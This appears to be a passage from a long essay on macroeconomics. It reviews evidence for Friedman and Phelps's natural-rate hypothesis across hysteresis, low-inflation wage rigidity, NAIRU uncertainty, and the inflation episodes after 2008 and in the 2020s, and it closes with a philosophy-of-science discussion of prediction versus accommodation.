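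The accelerationist prediction could still be right if the natural rate had risen. Its statistical counterpart is the NAIRU, the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment, which economists estimate as the unemployment rate at which inflation is steady. Richard Layard and colleagues put Britain's at 2.4 per cent for 1967–70 and 9.2 per cent for 1981–83. Their estimates for Germany rose from 1.3 to 6.2 per cent, and for France from 2.2 to 6.9. But a natural rate that follows actual unemployment upwards explains little unless something else accounts for its rise.

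Blanchard and Summers looked for such a cause in the British data. Unemployment benefits replaced 51 per cent of after-tax earnings in 1970 and 54 per cent in 1983, with no clear trend, although their purchasing power had grown and the eligibility rules had changed. An index of the mismatch between jobless workers and vacancies was about the same in 1982 as in 1970. Productivity growth had slowed and taxes on labour had risen, but Blanchard and Summers argued that these changes should eventually lower wages rather than employment. Over the previous century, productivity had risen enormously without a downward trend in unemployment.

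### How a recession could raise the natural rate

Blanchard and Summers proposed that high unemployment had raised the natural rate, an effect they called hysteresis. In the mechanism they favoured, employed "insiders" bargain over wages with little regard for "outsiders" who want jobs. Suppose a firm's 100 workers ask for the highest wage at which they all expect to keep their jobs. Demand then falls unexpectedly, and ten of them lose their jobs. In the next negotiation, the remaining 90 ask for the highest wage at which they expect to keep their own jobs. When demand recovers as everyone expected, the insiders take the gain as higher pay, and the firm does not rehire the ten.

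Blanchard and Summers considered two other mechanisms. The first was that firms may invest less in a recession and later have too few machines for the available workers. Blanchard and Summers doubted that this mattered much, since many countries had regained full employment after the Second World War despite losing a great deal of capital. The second was that people who are out of work for long periods may lose skills or stop looking for jobs. A companion paper, *Hysteresis in Unemployment*, describes theories in which the long-term unemployed put much less downward pressure on wages than people who have just lost their jobs.

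The equation from the earlier examples, in which each point of unemployment below the natural rate adds half a point to inflation, shows how much is at stake. In the extreme case, the natural rate is simply last year's unemployment rate, and the equation becomes

$$\pi_t - \pi_{t-1} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(u_t - u_{t-1})$$

Inflation now changes only when unemployment changes. If a government raises unemployment from 5 to 7 per cent, inflation falls by one point that year and then stops falling. To hold inflation at its new level, the government has to keep unemployment at 7 per cent permanently. The lasting trade-off that Friedman and Phelps had ruled out has returned, even though expected inflation still passes fully into actual inflation.

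In a milder case, the natural rate moves only part of the way towards actual unemployment. If 80 per cent of last year's excess unemployment carries over into this year's natural rate, and the government keeps unemployment at the natural rate, half of the original increase disappears in about three years. The trade-off is then temporary, as Friedman said, but reducing inflation causes considerably more unemployment than in his version. British unemployment eventually fell to about 5 per cent in the early 2000s, so the effects of hysteresis there may have been very persistent but were not permanent.

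### Evidence from 122 recessions

In *Should We Reject the Natural Rate Hypothesis?* (2018), Blanchard looked for the same effect in 22 advanced economies over fifty years, building on a 2015 study with Eugenio Cerutti and Summers. He identified 122 recessions and focused on the 22 in which a government or central bank had set out to lower inflation. A change in monetary policy clearly caused those recessions, so on Friedman's theory unemployment should later have returned to its earlier level.

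He compared average unemployment before each recession with the average several years afterwards. He left out the two years just before the recession in case they had been a boom. He tried many combinations of dates, with the later period starting anywhere from three to ten years after the recession ended. On average, unemployment was 1 to 3 percentage points higher in the later period. Depending on the dates, it rose in 15 to 19 of the 22 cases.

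The gap between unemployment and the natural rate seems too small to explain the whole rise in unemployment. A large gap should have made inflation fall quickly, but inflation fell by at most 0.4 points a year on average in the later period. Given the half-point slope in the equation above, unemployment was at most 0.8 points above the natural rate, which is less than the smallest average increase he found.

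Output gives weaker support, because it was below its earlier trend in only 55 per cent of the comparisons, partly because productivity was often higher than expected. Most of the 22 recessions happened in the early 1980s, so anything else that raised unemployment in that decade could have produced the same result.

Blanchard also reviewed evidence on individual workers. By then he thought the insider argument had been too strong, because insiders know that they could lose their jobs too, and firms can threaten to hire from the unemployed. He found more support for the effects of long unemployment. In American data for 1994 to 2012, 55 per cent of people who had been out of work for less than 27 weeks had a job 15 months later, compared with 40 per cent of those out of work for longer. Part of the reason may be that employers hire the best candidates first, but another study found that the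 two groups had been about equally likely to have a job two years earlier, which suggests that time out of work itself explains some of the gap.

Recessions also lead more people to claim disability benefits, and few who start receiving them ever stop. Blanchard estimated that high American unemployment after 2008 removed about 800,000 people from the labour force in this way. The unemployment rate excludes them because they are no longer looking for work.

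### Labour-market institutions and Blanchard's verdict

The main reply is that European governments raised the natural rate themselves. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, most made it harder to dismiss workers and increased unemployment benefits. Friedman had said that such policies could change the natural rate, so the rise in unemployment would not contradict him. Blanchard agrees that these policies probably raised the natural rate. But he notes that governments adopted them to limit unemployment and soften its effects, so the recessions were still an indirect cause.

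It is very difficult to tell whether policy raised the natural rate or whether it rose for other reasons. Steady inflation at 12 per cent unemployment indicates that the natural rate is about 12 per cent, but not why it reached that level. Tight money, expensive oil, slower productivity growth and new labour laws all came to Europe within about a decade, so their effects are hard to separate.

The United States also had tight money and expensive oil, yet its unemployment came back down. This suggests that a recession alone does not raise unemployment for decades, and that institutions affect how long high unemployment lasts. Strong job protection, for instance, makes insiders less afraid of losing their jobs, so high unemployment does less to hold down their wage demands. Blanchard finds this plausible but says that economists have not yet studied the differences between countries in depth.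 If this account is right, European institutions and tight monetary policy are compatible explanations, because each made the other more harmful.

Blanchard separates two parts of Friedman's hypothesis, the accelerationist prediction and the claim that monetary policy does not affect the natural rate. The European record mainly casts doubt on the second. He calls the evidence against the whole hypothesis "suggestive but not conclusive", and advises policymakers to keep it as their starting assumption while giving some weight to the alternatives. Hall and Sargent are more confident that the hypothesis has held up. Blanchard's position fits the evidence better. Even ordinary models without hysteresis imply that a recession raises the natural rate for a while, so the disagreement is about how long the effect lasts, and in Europe it seems to have lasted for many years.

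A study of recessions cannot show whether a boom would lower the natural rate by as much as a recession raises it. If it did, a government could create lasting jobs by raising inflation once. Blanchard found that long-term unemployment makes up a much larger share of the total when unemployment is high, so if lost skills are the main reason recessions raise the natural rate, a recession should raise it by more than a boom can lower it. Applications for disability benefits, however, showed no such asymmetry.

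## Low inflation, the 2008 recession and the inflation of the 2020s

From 1992 to 2020, American consumer prices never rose by as much as 4 per cent in a year. Inflation in the 1970s was too high to test whether people still build all the inflation they expect into wages and prices when prices rise by only 1 or 2 per cent a year. Phelps himself had doubted that they do.

### Money wages near zero inflation

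If unemployment ends up at the same rate whatever inflation is, a central bank might as well choose zero inflation. Many economists drew this lesson from the natural-rate hypothesis, and in the mid-1990s a bill in the US Senate would have made price stability the Federal Reserve's only goal. Akerlof, Perry and Dickens (1996), in *The Macroeconomics of Low Inflation*, set out this reasoning in order to challenge it. (Perry was the economist whose explanation of the 1960s had competed with Friedman's.)

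Some firms always do worse than others and need to lower their pay relative to the rest. Suppose pay elsewhere keeps up with prices, and a struggling firm needs to cut real wages by 2 per cent. With 3 per cent inflation, it can give a 1 per cent raise. With stable prices, it would have to cut money wages by 2 per cent, which employers hardly ever do because they fear that morale will suffer and people will leave. So the firm keeps paying too much and employs fewer people. Because some firms are always in this position, the loss of jobs lasts as long as inflation stays near zero.

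Akerlof, Perry and Dickens (1996), in *Low Inflation or No Inflation*, report that in 1962, when inflation was about 1 per cent, 47 per cent of production workers in non-union manufacturing got no general raise, but fewer than 0.1 per cent worked for a firm that made a general wage cut. Other economists had found that wage cuts were common, but they had compared the pay people reported in surveys a year apart. John Shea of the University of Maryland matched some of these people with their union contracts. The survey answers implied a pay cut in 21 per cent of cases, while the contracts showed one in only 1.3 per cent.

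To estimate the loss of jobs, Akerlof and colleagues simulated an economy of thousands of firms, each with its own good and bad luck. Lowering inflation from 3 per cent to zero raised unemployment permanently by 1 to 3 percentage points. Akerlof and Dickens (2007), in *Unfinished Business in the Macroeconomics of Low Inflation*, later reduced the argument to an equation that can be written as

$$u = H + \frac{S(\pi)}{k}$$

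$u$ is the unemployment rate at which inflation is steady, and $H$ is what that rate would be if firms could cut wages freely. $S(\pi)$ is the percentage by which the missing wage cuts raise real wages, and it shrinks as inflation rises. $k$ is the number of points by which one extra point of unemployment lowers inflation in the short run. If $k$ is one half, wages that are 1 per cent too high add two points to unemployment. In their main simulation, unemployment rose by 1.5 points when inflation fell from 2 per cent to zero, which requires $S$ to rise by only about three-quarters of 1 per cent.

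Studies of individual firms suggest a much smaller effect, with a 1 per cent rise in wages reducing employment by only 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. Akerlof and Dickens reply that these studies hold other firms' wages and total income fixed, whereas the missing wage cuts affect the whole economy. That is a reasonable answer, but their calculation divides by the slope, $k$, so the result is very sensitive to its value. Many later estimates of $k$ are well below one half, and at 0.2 the same small rise in $S$ would add almost four percentage points to unemployment, which is hard to believe.

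Post-war inflation was seldom low enough to show clearly whether Akerlof and colleagues' model was better than the standard one, and it fitted the post-war data only marginally better. It did much better on the 1930s. The standard model implies that prices should have kept falling, but they did not. Akerlof and colleagues' model, with coefficients from post-war data, reproduced the actual pattern of early deflation followed by small rises and falls. However, New Deal laws also raised wages and prices directly in those years, so the good fit may be partly luck.

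A second paper, *Near Rational Wage and Price Setting and the Long Run Phillips Curve* (Akerlof, Perry and Dickens, 2000), derived a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment from inattention. If many people ignore inflation while it is low, expected inflation does not pass fully into wages. In the paper's main simulation, lowering inflation from 2.6 per cent to zero again added 1.5 percentage points to unemployment. Gordon had tried much the same idea in 1972, with a coefficient on expected inflation that rises with inflation.

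Both papers contradict Friedman's first premise, that workers and firms care only about real wages, and Phelps's coefficient of one on expected inflation, but only when inflation is near zero. Neither gives a government reason to expect that raising inflation from 4 per cent to 8 would produce a lasting rise in employment.

### Newer estimates of the long-run curve

Estimates from national data vary widely. According to *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (2019), Robert King and Mark Watson found in 1994 that a permanent rise of one percentage point in American inflation lowers unemployment by between 0.2 and 1.3 percentage points, depending on the period and on how they separated cause from effect.

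Ascari, Bonomolo and Haque (2023), in *The Long-Run Phillips Curve is ... a Curve*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They estimated how the American economy's normal level of output varies with the long-run trend of inflation, allowing the relation to change at some threshold. They found that trend inflation made no difference to output below about 4 per cent. In a later version, they found that each percentage point above the threshold went with about 1 per cent less output. In their SUERF summary, *The Long-Run Phillips Curve is a Curve*, they put the average loss of output during the high inflation of the 1970s at about 2 per cent.

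The finding for inflation below 4 per cent supports Friedman and Phelps, and the loss above 4 per cent resembles the upward-sloping curve Friedman described in his Nobel lecture. The finding does not refute Akerlof and colleagues, because trend inflation in the United States has hardly ever been close to zero since 1960. Theorists still take their mechanism seriously. *Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity and the Optimal Inflation Target* describes a long-run Phillips curve that is almost vertical at high inflation and flattens at low inflation.

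### The width of the NAIRU

A central bank that accepts the natural-rate hypothesis would like to know the natural rate, but until the mid-1990s economists published estimates of its statistical counterpart, the NAIRU, without saying how precise they were. In *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy*, Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997) calculated the margin of error by testing possible values and keeping those they could not reject statistically. For 1994, with a broad index of prices, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4.3 to 7.3 per cent. The narrowest interval they found with other price indexes was 4.8 to 6.6 per cent.

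Their simplest equation shows why the interval is so wide. Fitted to yearly data for 1962 to 1995, it is

$$\pi_t - \pi_{t-1} = 2.73 - 0.44\,u_{t-1}$$

Inflation is steady at 6.2 per cent unemployment, where the right-hand side is zero. The slope is fairly clear, since inflation rose in six of the seven years that came after a year with unemployment below 5 per cent. But other things also affect inflation, and the points scatter widely around the line. Inflation hardly changed in the year after 1967, when unemployment was 3.8 per cent, or in the year after 1985, when unemployment was above 7 per cent.

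So the data support the claim that lower unemployment makes inflation rise, but are little help in finding the unemployment rate at which the rise begins. Staiger and colleagues found that three imaginary forecasters who put the NAIRU at 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5 per cent would have been about equally accurate from 1985 to 1995. The uncertainty matters more to a central bank deciding whether to stop an expansion. Official estimates of the NAIRU in 1996 were 5.7 or 5.8 per cent. Unemployment then fell to 4.0 per cent in 2000, below the whole interval, yet prices other than food and energy rose by 2.4 per cent that year, less than the 2.7 per cent of 1996.

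Estimates of the natural rate fell again after the 2008 recession. Federal Reserve policymakers' median estimate of the longer-run unemployment rate went from about 5 per cent in 2015 to 4.1 per cent at the end of 2019, as actual unemployment kept falling and inflation did not rise sharply. This supports Friedman's warning against aiming at the natural rate, but the theory is of limited use for setting interest rates if the natural rate can be anywhere in a range of three percentage points.

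### The deflation that did not come

American unemployment stayed above 7 per cent for five years from 2009. According to the accelerationist prediction, inflation should have kept falling. Laurence Ball and Sandeep Mazumder fitted a simple Phillips curve to pre-recession data and found that it "predicts a deflation that did not occur" (quoted in Vansteenberghe).

The next table repeats the exercise with the straight-line equation from earlier examples, in which the natural rate is 5 per cent and each extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by half a point. The inflation figures are for consumer prices excluding food and energy, starting at 2.3 per cent in 2008.

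| Year | Unemployment | Actual inflation | People expect last year's inflation | People expect 2%, same slope | People expect 2%, slope of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 9.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% | −0.2% | 1.1% |
| 2010 | 9.6% | 1.0% | −2.2% | −0.3% | 1.1% |
| 2011 | 8.9% | 1.7% | −4.1% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 2012 | 8.1% | 2.1% | −5.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 2013 | 7.4% | 1.8% | −6.9% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 2014 | 6.2% | 1.7% | −7.5% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

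The last figure in the accelerationist column is wrong by nine percentage points, and a different natural rate does not correct the error. Even with a natural rate of 6.5 per cent, the theory predicts that prices would have been falling by about 3 per cent a year by 2013. Assuming that the natural rate jumped to 9 or 10 per cent and then fell alongside unemployment could make the prediction fit, but the natural rate would then explain nothing.

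The usual explanation for why inflation did not keep falling after the 2008 recession is that expectations were anchored. People expected inflation near the Federal Reserve's target of 2 per cent, even when actual inflation moved. High unemployment then keeps inflation lower but does not reduce it further every year. Anchoring alone still implies inflation around zero in 2009–11, so the Phillips curve also has to be flatter to match actual inflation. Ball and Mazumder estimated that it was, and that it had also been flat before 1973, when inflation was low and stable.

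Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko pointed instead to households' expectations of inflation, which rose between 2009 and 2011. They found that the Phillips curve's old slope fitted well if firms shared those expectations. *The intermittent Phillips curve* (2025) accounts for the episode by letting inflation respond differently to lasting and brief changes in unemployment. Because three or four explanations can fit this one episode, a good fit is weak evidence for any of them.

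Anchoring contradicts adaptive expectations and the accelerationist prediction built on them. What it implies for the natural-rate hypothesis is less clear. Taken literally, the last column describes a trade-off in which a government could hold unemployment at 3 per cent permanently if it accepted inflation of 2.4 per cent. Friedman would answer that people expect 2 per cent only because the central bank keeps bringing inflation back to it, and that they would stop expecting it if the bank stopped doing so. The years from 2009 to 2019 didn't test that answer, since inflation never stayed far from 2 per cent for long.

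Mankiw and Reis call the decade "yet another vindication" of Friedman, because the slope and position of the curve shifted and earlier estimates failed. That description fits his general point that a fitted Phillips curve depends on what people expect, but it leaves out that one of the failed estimates was the accelerationist equation, which economists had taken from Friedman's address.

### How a good central bank hides the curve

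In 2020 Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argued that flat estimates of the Phillips curve may be misleading. If a central bank sets policy well, they argued, the curve should disappear from the data even though it still governs wages and prices.

Suppose people expect 2 per cent inflation, the natural rate of unemployment is 5 per cent, and the true slope of the Phillips curve is one half. The central bank wants to keep unemployment close to 5 per cent and inflation close to 2 per cent.

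| What happens | What the central bank does | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending surges or slumps | Cancels it with interest rates | 5% | 2% |
| Higher costs add 2 points to inflation | Accepts some unemployment to limit the rise | 7% | 3% |
| Lower costs take 2 points off inflation | Accepts a boom to limit the fall | 3% | 1% |

The central bank offsets changes in demand, which would have moved the economy along the curve, so their effects do not appear in the data. The shocks to costs remain, and in the years when they occur, inflation is higher when unemployment is higher. A researcher who fits a line through the points therefore gets a slope of positive one half, although the Phillips curve slopes downward. The line reflects how the bank responds to cost shocks and can't be used to estimate how unemployment affects prices.

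The argument also explains why forecasts based on the NAIRU were no better than assuming next year's inflation would equal last year's, as Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian showed in 2001. If a central bank acts on every useful forecast of inflation, its actions change inflation and make the forecast wrong.

McLeay and Tenreyro suggest ways to estimate the curve's slope, such as controlling for costs or comparing regions that share a central bank, as Hazell and colleagues did with American states. They assume that the curve exists, so their argument shows only that a flat relationship in the data is not evidence against it. It is also unclear how much of the flattening their argument explains. Vansteenberghe cites one team that found strong support for a real fall in the slope after 1990, and another that found a stable slope and a change in demand, as McLeay and Tenreyro's argument implies.

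A second reason the low-inflation decades are poor evidence about Friedman and Phelps's prediction is that the Federal Reserve mostly did not try to exploit the trade-off between inflation and unemployment after the 1980s. The trade-off can be seen wearing off only when a central bank tries to exploit it.

### The inflation of 2021–23

| Year | Unemployment rate (%) | Rise in consumer prices (%) |
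|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 2022 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 2023 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2024 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

After the pandemic, inflation rose more than it had in forty years, and most forecasters failed to predict it. In June 2021 the median Federal Reserve policymaker expected the price index for personal consumption expenditures to rise 2.1 per cent in 2022, but it rose about 6 per cent. Many who predicted the rise in inflation then failed to predict its fall. In June 2022 Lawrence Summers said that containing inflation would take five years of 6 per cent unemployment, two years of 7.5 per cent or one year of 10 per cent. If the natural rate is 5 per cent, the percentage points of unemployment above it, multiplied by the number of years, equal five in each case.

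In the 2020s, inflation fell by five percentage points in two years while unemployment stayed at or below 4 per cent. Under Volcker, each point of disinflation had required the equivalent of one to two extra percentage points of unemployment for a year. If the Phillips curve were linear and the natural rate near 4 per cent, inflation should have stayed at about 8 per cent.

Some economists made better forecasts. Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller of the Federal Reserve argued in July 2022 that the labour market could cool through fewer vacancies instead of more unemployment. Crust, Lansing and Petrosky-Nadeau (2023), in *Reducing Inflation along a Nonlinear Phillips Curve*, made a similar case using a curve that relates inflation to the number of unemployed people per vacancy. Their forecast was easier because inflation had already fallen somewhat by then, but the San Francisco Fed's *Inflation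 Decline Continues to Support a Soft Landing* reports that the next fifteen months of data also stayed close to the curve.

### Supply shocks or a bend in the curve

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, and Blanchard used equations for wages, prices and expectations to separate the sources of the inflation. They attributed most of the surge to "shocks to prices given wages", as quoted by Vansteenberghe, which included jumps in energy and food prices and shortages of particular goods. Tight labour markets contributed less at first, but Bernanke and Blanchard expected their effect to last longer. If they were right, inflation fell mainly because energy prices stopped rising and the shortages ended. It could fall without a recession because people still expected low inflation in the long run. In the 1970s, by contrast, each surge had left inflation higher than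 before.

Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson put more weight on the labour market. They argue that the curve is nearly flat when there are more unemployed people than vacancies and steep when there are fewer, because firms then have to outbid each other for workers. The ratio of vacancies to unemployed people peaked at about two in March 2022 and had fallen to about one by early 2025, mostly because vacancies dropped. The labour market therefore moved a long way down the steep part of the curve while the unemployment rate hardly changed. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Literature on Non-linear Phillips Curves* (2026) attributes such bends to the difficulty of filling jobs when few people are looking and to the reluctance to cut money wages.

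Economists disagree about whether the Phillips curve bends, becoming steeper when labour markets are tight. Benigno and Eggertsson say they cannot locate the bend precisely, and their 2024 version drew the curve without controlling for supply shocks. Bernanke and Blanchard looked for a bend and found none. Paul Beaudry and colleagues found that the evidence for one was "very fragile" and depended on whose expectations went into the equation. In 2026, Ricardo Reis still found a bend, but a smaller one. Data from American cities and euro-area countries also point to a steeper curve in tight labour markets. Since a bend and supply shocks could both have contributed to inflation, a moderate bend combined with large supply shocks seems the most likely explanation.

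Unemployment alone was a bad guide to inflation. It was the same in 2022 and 2023 and almost the same in 2019, but inflation was 8.0 per cent in 2022, 4.1 per cent in 2023 and 1.8 per cent in 2019. Phelps's wage model, which includes vacancies and competing firms, accounts for the episode better than Friedman's address does. The episode barely tested the natural-rate hypothesis, because high inflation didn't last long enough to show whether it could have kept unemployment down.

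### What the Federal Reserve had learned

The Federal Reserve did not raise interest rates until March 2022, a year after inflation had passed its target. In 2020 it had changed its strategy, promising to respond to "shortfalls" of employment instead of "deviations", so that low unemployment alone would no longer be a reason to raise rates. In a model Petrosky-Nadeau describes in *Economic Notes*, this change in wording raises average inflation by about 0.9 percentage points, but interest rates are almost never stuck at zero.

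Sargent and Noah Williams offered a deeper explanation in 2025, which QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* reproduces with public data. Their simulated central bank re-estimates a Phillips curve every quarter and then sets the interest rate that is best according to that estimate, much as the government did in Phelps's 1967 model. By 2019 its estimates imply that bursts of inflation fade quickly and that unemployment hardly affects inflation. It also overestimates the slack in the economy, the same mistake that Orphanides found in the 1970s. So when inflation jumps in 2021, the estimates imply that waiting is safe and that raising rates would cause a lot of unemployment. If the bank had still been using its estimates from January 2000, it would have raised rates above 4 per cent before the real Federal Reserve raised them at all.

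Sargent and Williams trace those beliefs to the bank's own earlier policy. In their model of the true economy, a central bank that responds strongly to inflation makes inflation fade faster and, under some further conditions, makes the measured curve flatter. The bank had mistaken these effects for fixed features of the economy, but they would last only as long as it kept responding strongly. This is McLeay and Tenreyro's argument applied to the central bank's own beliefs, and it is also the Lucas critique.

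The evidence for this story is weaker than it looks. The recommended and actual interest rates have a correlation of 0.95 from 1991 to 2025, but the artificial bank starts each quarter from the previous quarter's actual rate and is designed to avoid large changes, so its recommendations could hardly have strayed far. Sargent and Williams also freeze its beliefs in 2020 and 2021, when the data were most erratic, and they acknowledge that government deficits offer another explanation. The bank's belief that inflation would fade was also at least partly right. Inflation fell with hardly any extra unemployment, although the Federal Reserve was raising rates sharply for much of the decline.

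### Research on the slope and the position in 2026

Recent work suggests that the slope of the Phillips curve depends on which variable inflation is plotted against. In February 2026 economists writing in Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, related inflation to firms' costs instead of unemployment and found a slope three to ten times as large as the usual estimates. Prices follow costs closely, but costs respond only weakly to unemployment. A companion post, *Does the Phillips Curve Steepen When Costs Surge?* (2026), adds that large shocks can move inflation more than proportionally. In the euro area, the ECB's *What regional data tell us about the euro area Phillips curve* (2026) finds that inflation responds modestly to slack and that expectations account for much of its movement. These studies concern the short-run curve, which Friedman and Phelps never denied, and provide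 little evidence on whether it fades over time.

American inflation has risen again. *Weekly Update* (fedagenda, 2026) reports that the PCE index rose 3.7 per cent over the year to April 2026. Unemployment has been steady at a little over 4 per cent since the start of 2025, close to Federal Reserve policymakers' median estimate of 4.2 per cent for the longer-run rate, made in December 2025. In *Labor Market in Balance but Inflation Elevated and Uncertain* (July 2026), Mertens blamed energy prices for pushing inflation further from the target. The Greater Phoenix Economic Council's *State of the Region with the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco* (2026) links higher oil prices to the conflict in Iran.

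The curve that worked well in 2023 and 2024 no longer fits. In a note that the investment firm Marcellus quotes in *When the Curve Moves, It's Hard to Stick the Landing*, Petrosky-Nadeau calculates that with one unemployed person per vacancy, the curve implies PCE inflation, excluding food and energy, of about 2.5 per cent. The actual rate over the year to May 2026 was 3.4 per cent. He thinks the curve has moved outward, and names tariffs and energy as likely reasons.

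Higher expected inflation would move the curve in the same way. Inflation has now been above target for five years, and Friedman's theory allows steady inflation of 3 per cent at the natural rate if people have come to expect it. If the cause is tariffs and oil, inflation should fall back once those prices stop rising. But if expectations have risen by a point, inflation will stay near 3 per cent until unemployment has been above the natural rate for a while. Lowering it by that point would take two point-years of excess unemployment with a slope of one half, or five with a slope of 0.2.

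## What made the argument credible before the evidence came

By 1980 an economist could easily construct a theory in which inflation and unemployment rise together, because it could be fitted to data from the 1970s. Friedman and Phelps published theirs in 1967 and 1968, when recent American data still closely fit a downward-sloping curve. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1840s about whether it matters that a theory came before the evidence. Their arguments help to distinguish the support the theory gained in the 1970s from the reasons a careful reader already had to believe it in 1968.

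### Predicting a fact and fitting one

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) says that a theory predicts a fact if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and accommodates it if people already knew it. William Whewell, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, thought that a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance.

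Patrick Maher gave a modern version of the idea in 1988. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, then lists the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now make the same prediction for the hundredth toss, and the same 99 results fit what each has said, but nearly everyone would trust the second person more. Predicting 99 tosses correctly by luck is extremely unlikely, so that person almost certainly has a reliable method.

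People who already know the facts can also adjust a theory until it fits them, which the philosopher Peter Lipton called fudging. Northcott, in *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics*, gives the example of a rise in the dollar. Afterwards, people can explain it by interest rates, good manufacturing figures, political trouble abroad or traders taking profits, and each explanation fits, but few people will have predicted the rise the day before.

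King and Watson (1994), in *The post-war U.S. Phillips curve*, describe a similar episode after the 1970s. Keynesian models had failed to predict that average inflation and unemployment would both rise, so forecasters required the long-run trade-off to be zero and added variables for supply shocks. The revised models forecast reasonably well in the short term, but the forecasters had made these changes after they had seen both rates rise.

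John Stuart Mill rejected Whewell's view that prediction has a special virtue, and John Maynard Keynes gave a more useful version of the objection in 1921, calling that virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that someone who proposes a theory before seeing the data usually has grounds for it in what people already know, and that those grounds make the theory more believable, while a mere guess is no more believable for having come before the data.

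*State of the field*, by Douglas and Magnus, reports that philosophers still disagree considerably about whether predicting a fact supports a theory more than accommodating it afterward. John Worrall's position is probably the most helpful for the Phillips curve. He asks whether the theorist needed the fact to set a number the theory had left open. Here that number is the coefficient on expected inflation. Forecasters who set it to one after seeing the 1970s can't use that decade as evidence for their equation. Friedman and Phelps had already set it to one on theoretical grounds, so the 1970s could count for or against them.

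Friedman and Phelps made one successful prediction, compared with the 99 tosses that Maher's caller got right. Someone who picks a direction at random will be right half the time, so one such success is weak evidence that a method is reliable. Most of the argument's credibility therefore has to come from the grounds Keynes had in mind.

### How clear a test the 1970s were

In a 1981 review of lectures by Tobin, Lucas wrote that Friedman and Phelps could not have foreseen the inflation of the 1970s. But their reasoning led to a conditional forecast that a decade of high inflation should not have less unemployment on average than a decade of low inflation. After the high inflation of the 1970s, Lucas said Friedman and Phelps had been right, and called the result as clear-cut as any macroeconomics was ever likely to see.

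The rival view, that higher inflation could permanently lower unemployment, fitted the 1970s badly. *What did Lucas and Sargent mean* (2015) quotes a 1978 passage in which Lucas and Sargent wrote that, on the Keynesian models, the inflationary 1970s should have had the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s. Inflation averaged 2.4 per cent in the 1960s and 7.1 per cent in the 1970s. King and Watson used data for 1954 to 1969 to estimate how far a permanent extra point of inflation lowers unemployment, if the inflation comes from faster growth in demand. Their estimate was 1.3 points with assumptions like Solow's and Gordon's, and 0.47 points with assumptions closer to the monetarists'. By a rough calculation, even the smaller estimate implies that average unemployment should have fallen from 4.8 per cent in the 1960s to about 2.6 per cent in the 1970s, and the larger one implies a rate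 below zero. Average unemployment actually rose to 6.2 per cent.

Not all of the inflation of the 1970s came from demand. Tobin (1980) considered the extraordinary changes in the supplies and prices of particular commodities the major economic events of the decade. Someone who believes in a lasting trade-off can argue that oil and food prices raised both inflation and unemployment, and that tighter policy would have raised unemployment further. King and Watson's estimates are consistent with this view. Using Solow's and Gordon's assumptions, they still found a lasting trade-off after 1970, of 0.57 percentage points of unemployment for each point of inflation. Other assumptions reduced the trade-off to almost nothing, and all the sets of assumptions, including Solow's and Gordon's, fitted the data equally well.

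On Northcott's account, the strength of evidence depends on how much more probable the facts are on one theory than on its rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a decade like the 1970s had an 80 per cent chance of happening if Friedman and Phelps were right, and a 20 per cent chance if there was a lasting trade-off. A reader who began with even odds should then be 80 per cent confident in Friedman and Phelps. If the shocks made such a decade fairly likely on either view, say 90 per cent and 50 per cent, the same reader should be only about 64 per cent confident. The decade's averages alone therefore don't justify a verdict as strong as Lucas's. The rise in inflation before 1970 and its fall after 1980 strengthen the case, because oil explains less of the rise, and a lasting trade-off can't easily explain why low unemployment returned after the fall.

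### What a reader could have checked in 1968

The argument was credible mainly because Friedman and Phelps could point out that the data behind the curve all came from times without sustained high inflation, a condition that a policy of permanent inflation would end. Phillips had fitted his curve to a period when prices had no lasting upward trend, and American inflation had been close to 1 per cent in the early 1960s. Readers could confirm this from published statistics. Nobody had seen how the American curve behaved when people expected 5 per cent inflation year after year.

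Any fitted curve depends on many conditions, most of which turn out not to matter. The post-war American curve, for example, was fitted to data from a period without floating exchange rates. Friedman and Phelps pointed to a gap in the data, but they also explained why the policy itself would move the curve, and in which direction. Cochrane, an economist who wrote about Friedman's address on its fiftieth anniversary, compares the prediction to the home run that Babe Ruth is supposed to have called in advance. He also finds it interesting that Friedman, who was known as an empiricist, relied here mostly on theory.

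The argument rested on the very general theory that people care about what money buys. The simple curve contradicted this theory because it used only money wages. Nelson and Schwartz (2007), in *The Impact of Milton Friedman on Modern Monetary Economics*, point out that subtracting actual inflation from wage growth would not have fixed the curve, because the equation would then have described real wages and left inflation undetermined. Friedman instead subtracted the inflation people expected.

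Friedman and Phelps's argument rested on the principle that people care about what their money will buy rather than how much of it they have. Economists already applied this principle to every other market, and American car workers had had contracts since 1948 that raised their pay automatically with the cost of living. The principle has held up well at inflation rates of 5 or 10 per cent, but it is less secure near zero. It also doesn't show how quickly people will adjust to inflation, which turned out to be the problem with Sargent and Wallace's use of it.

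Friedman and Phelps predicted the direction of the change but not its size. That made their claim easier to believe beforehand, because fewer things had to be true. If Friedman had put the natural rate at 4 per cent, he would have looked badly wrong by 1976, when unemployment was 7.7 per cent and inflation was well above its level of the early 1960s. But a correct prediction of direction alone supports their argument less than one that also gets the size right. The prediction was still risky, because the accepted view implied the opposite direction.

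Friedman and Phelps reached the conclusion separately, which gave it some added credibility, but they shared the assumptions that mattered most. The main benefit of having two accounts of the labour market was that the argument could still hold if one of them was mistaken. A reader who spotted the inconsistency in Friedman's passage on wages could rely instead on Phelps's model, in which firms compete for staff and workers don't have to misread their pay.

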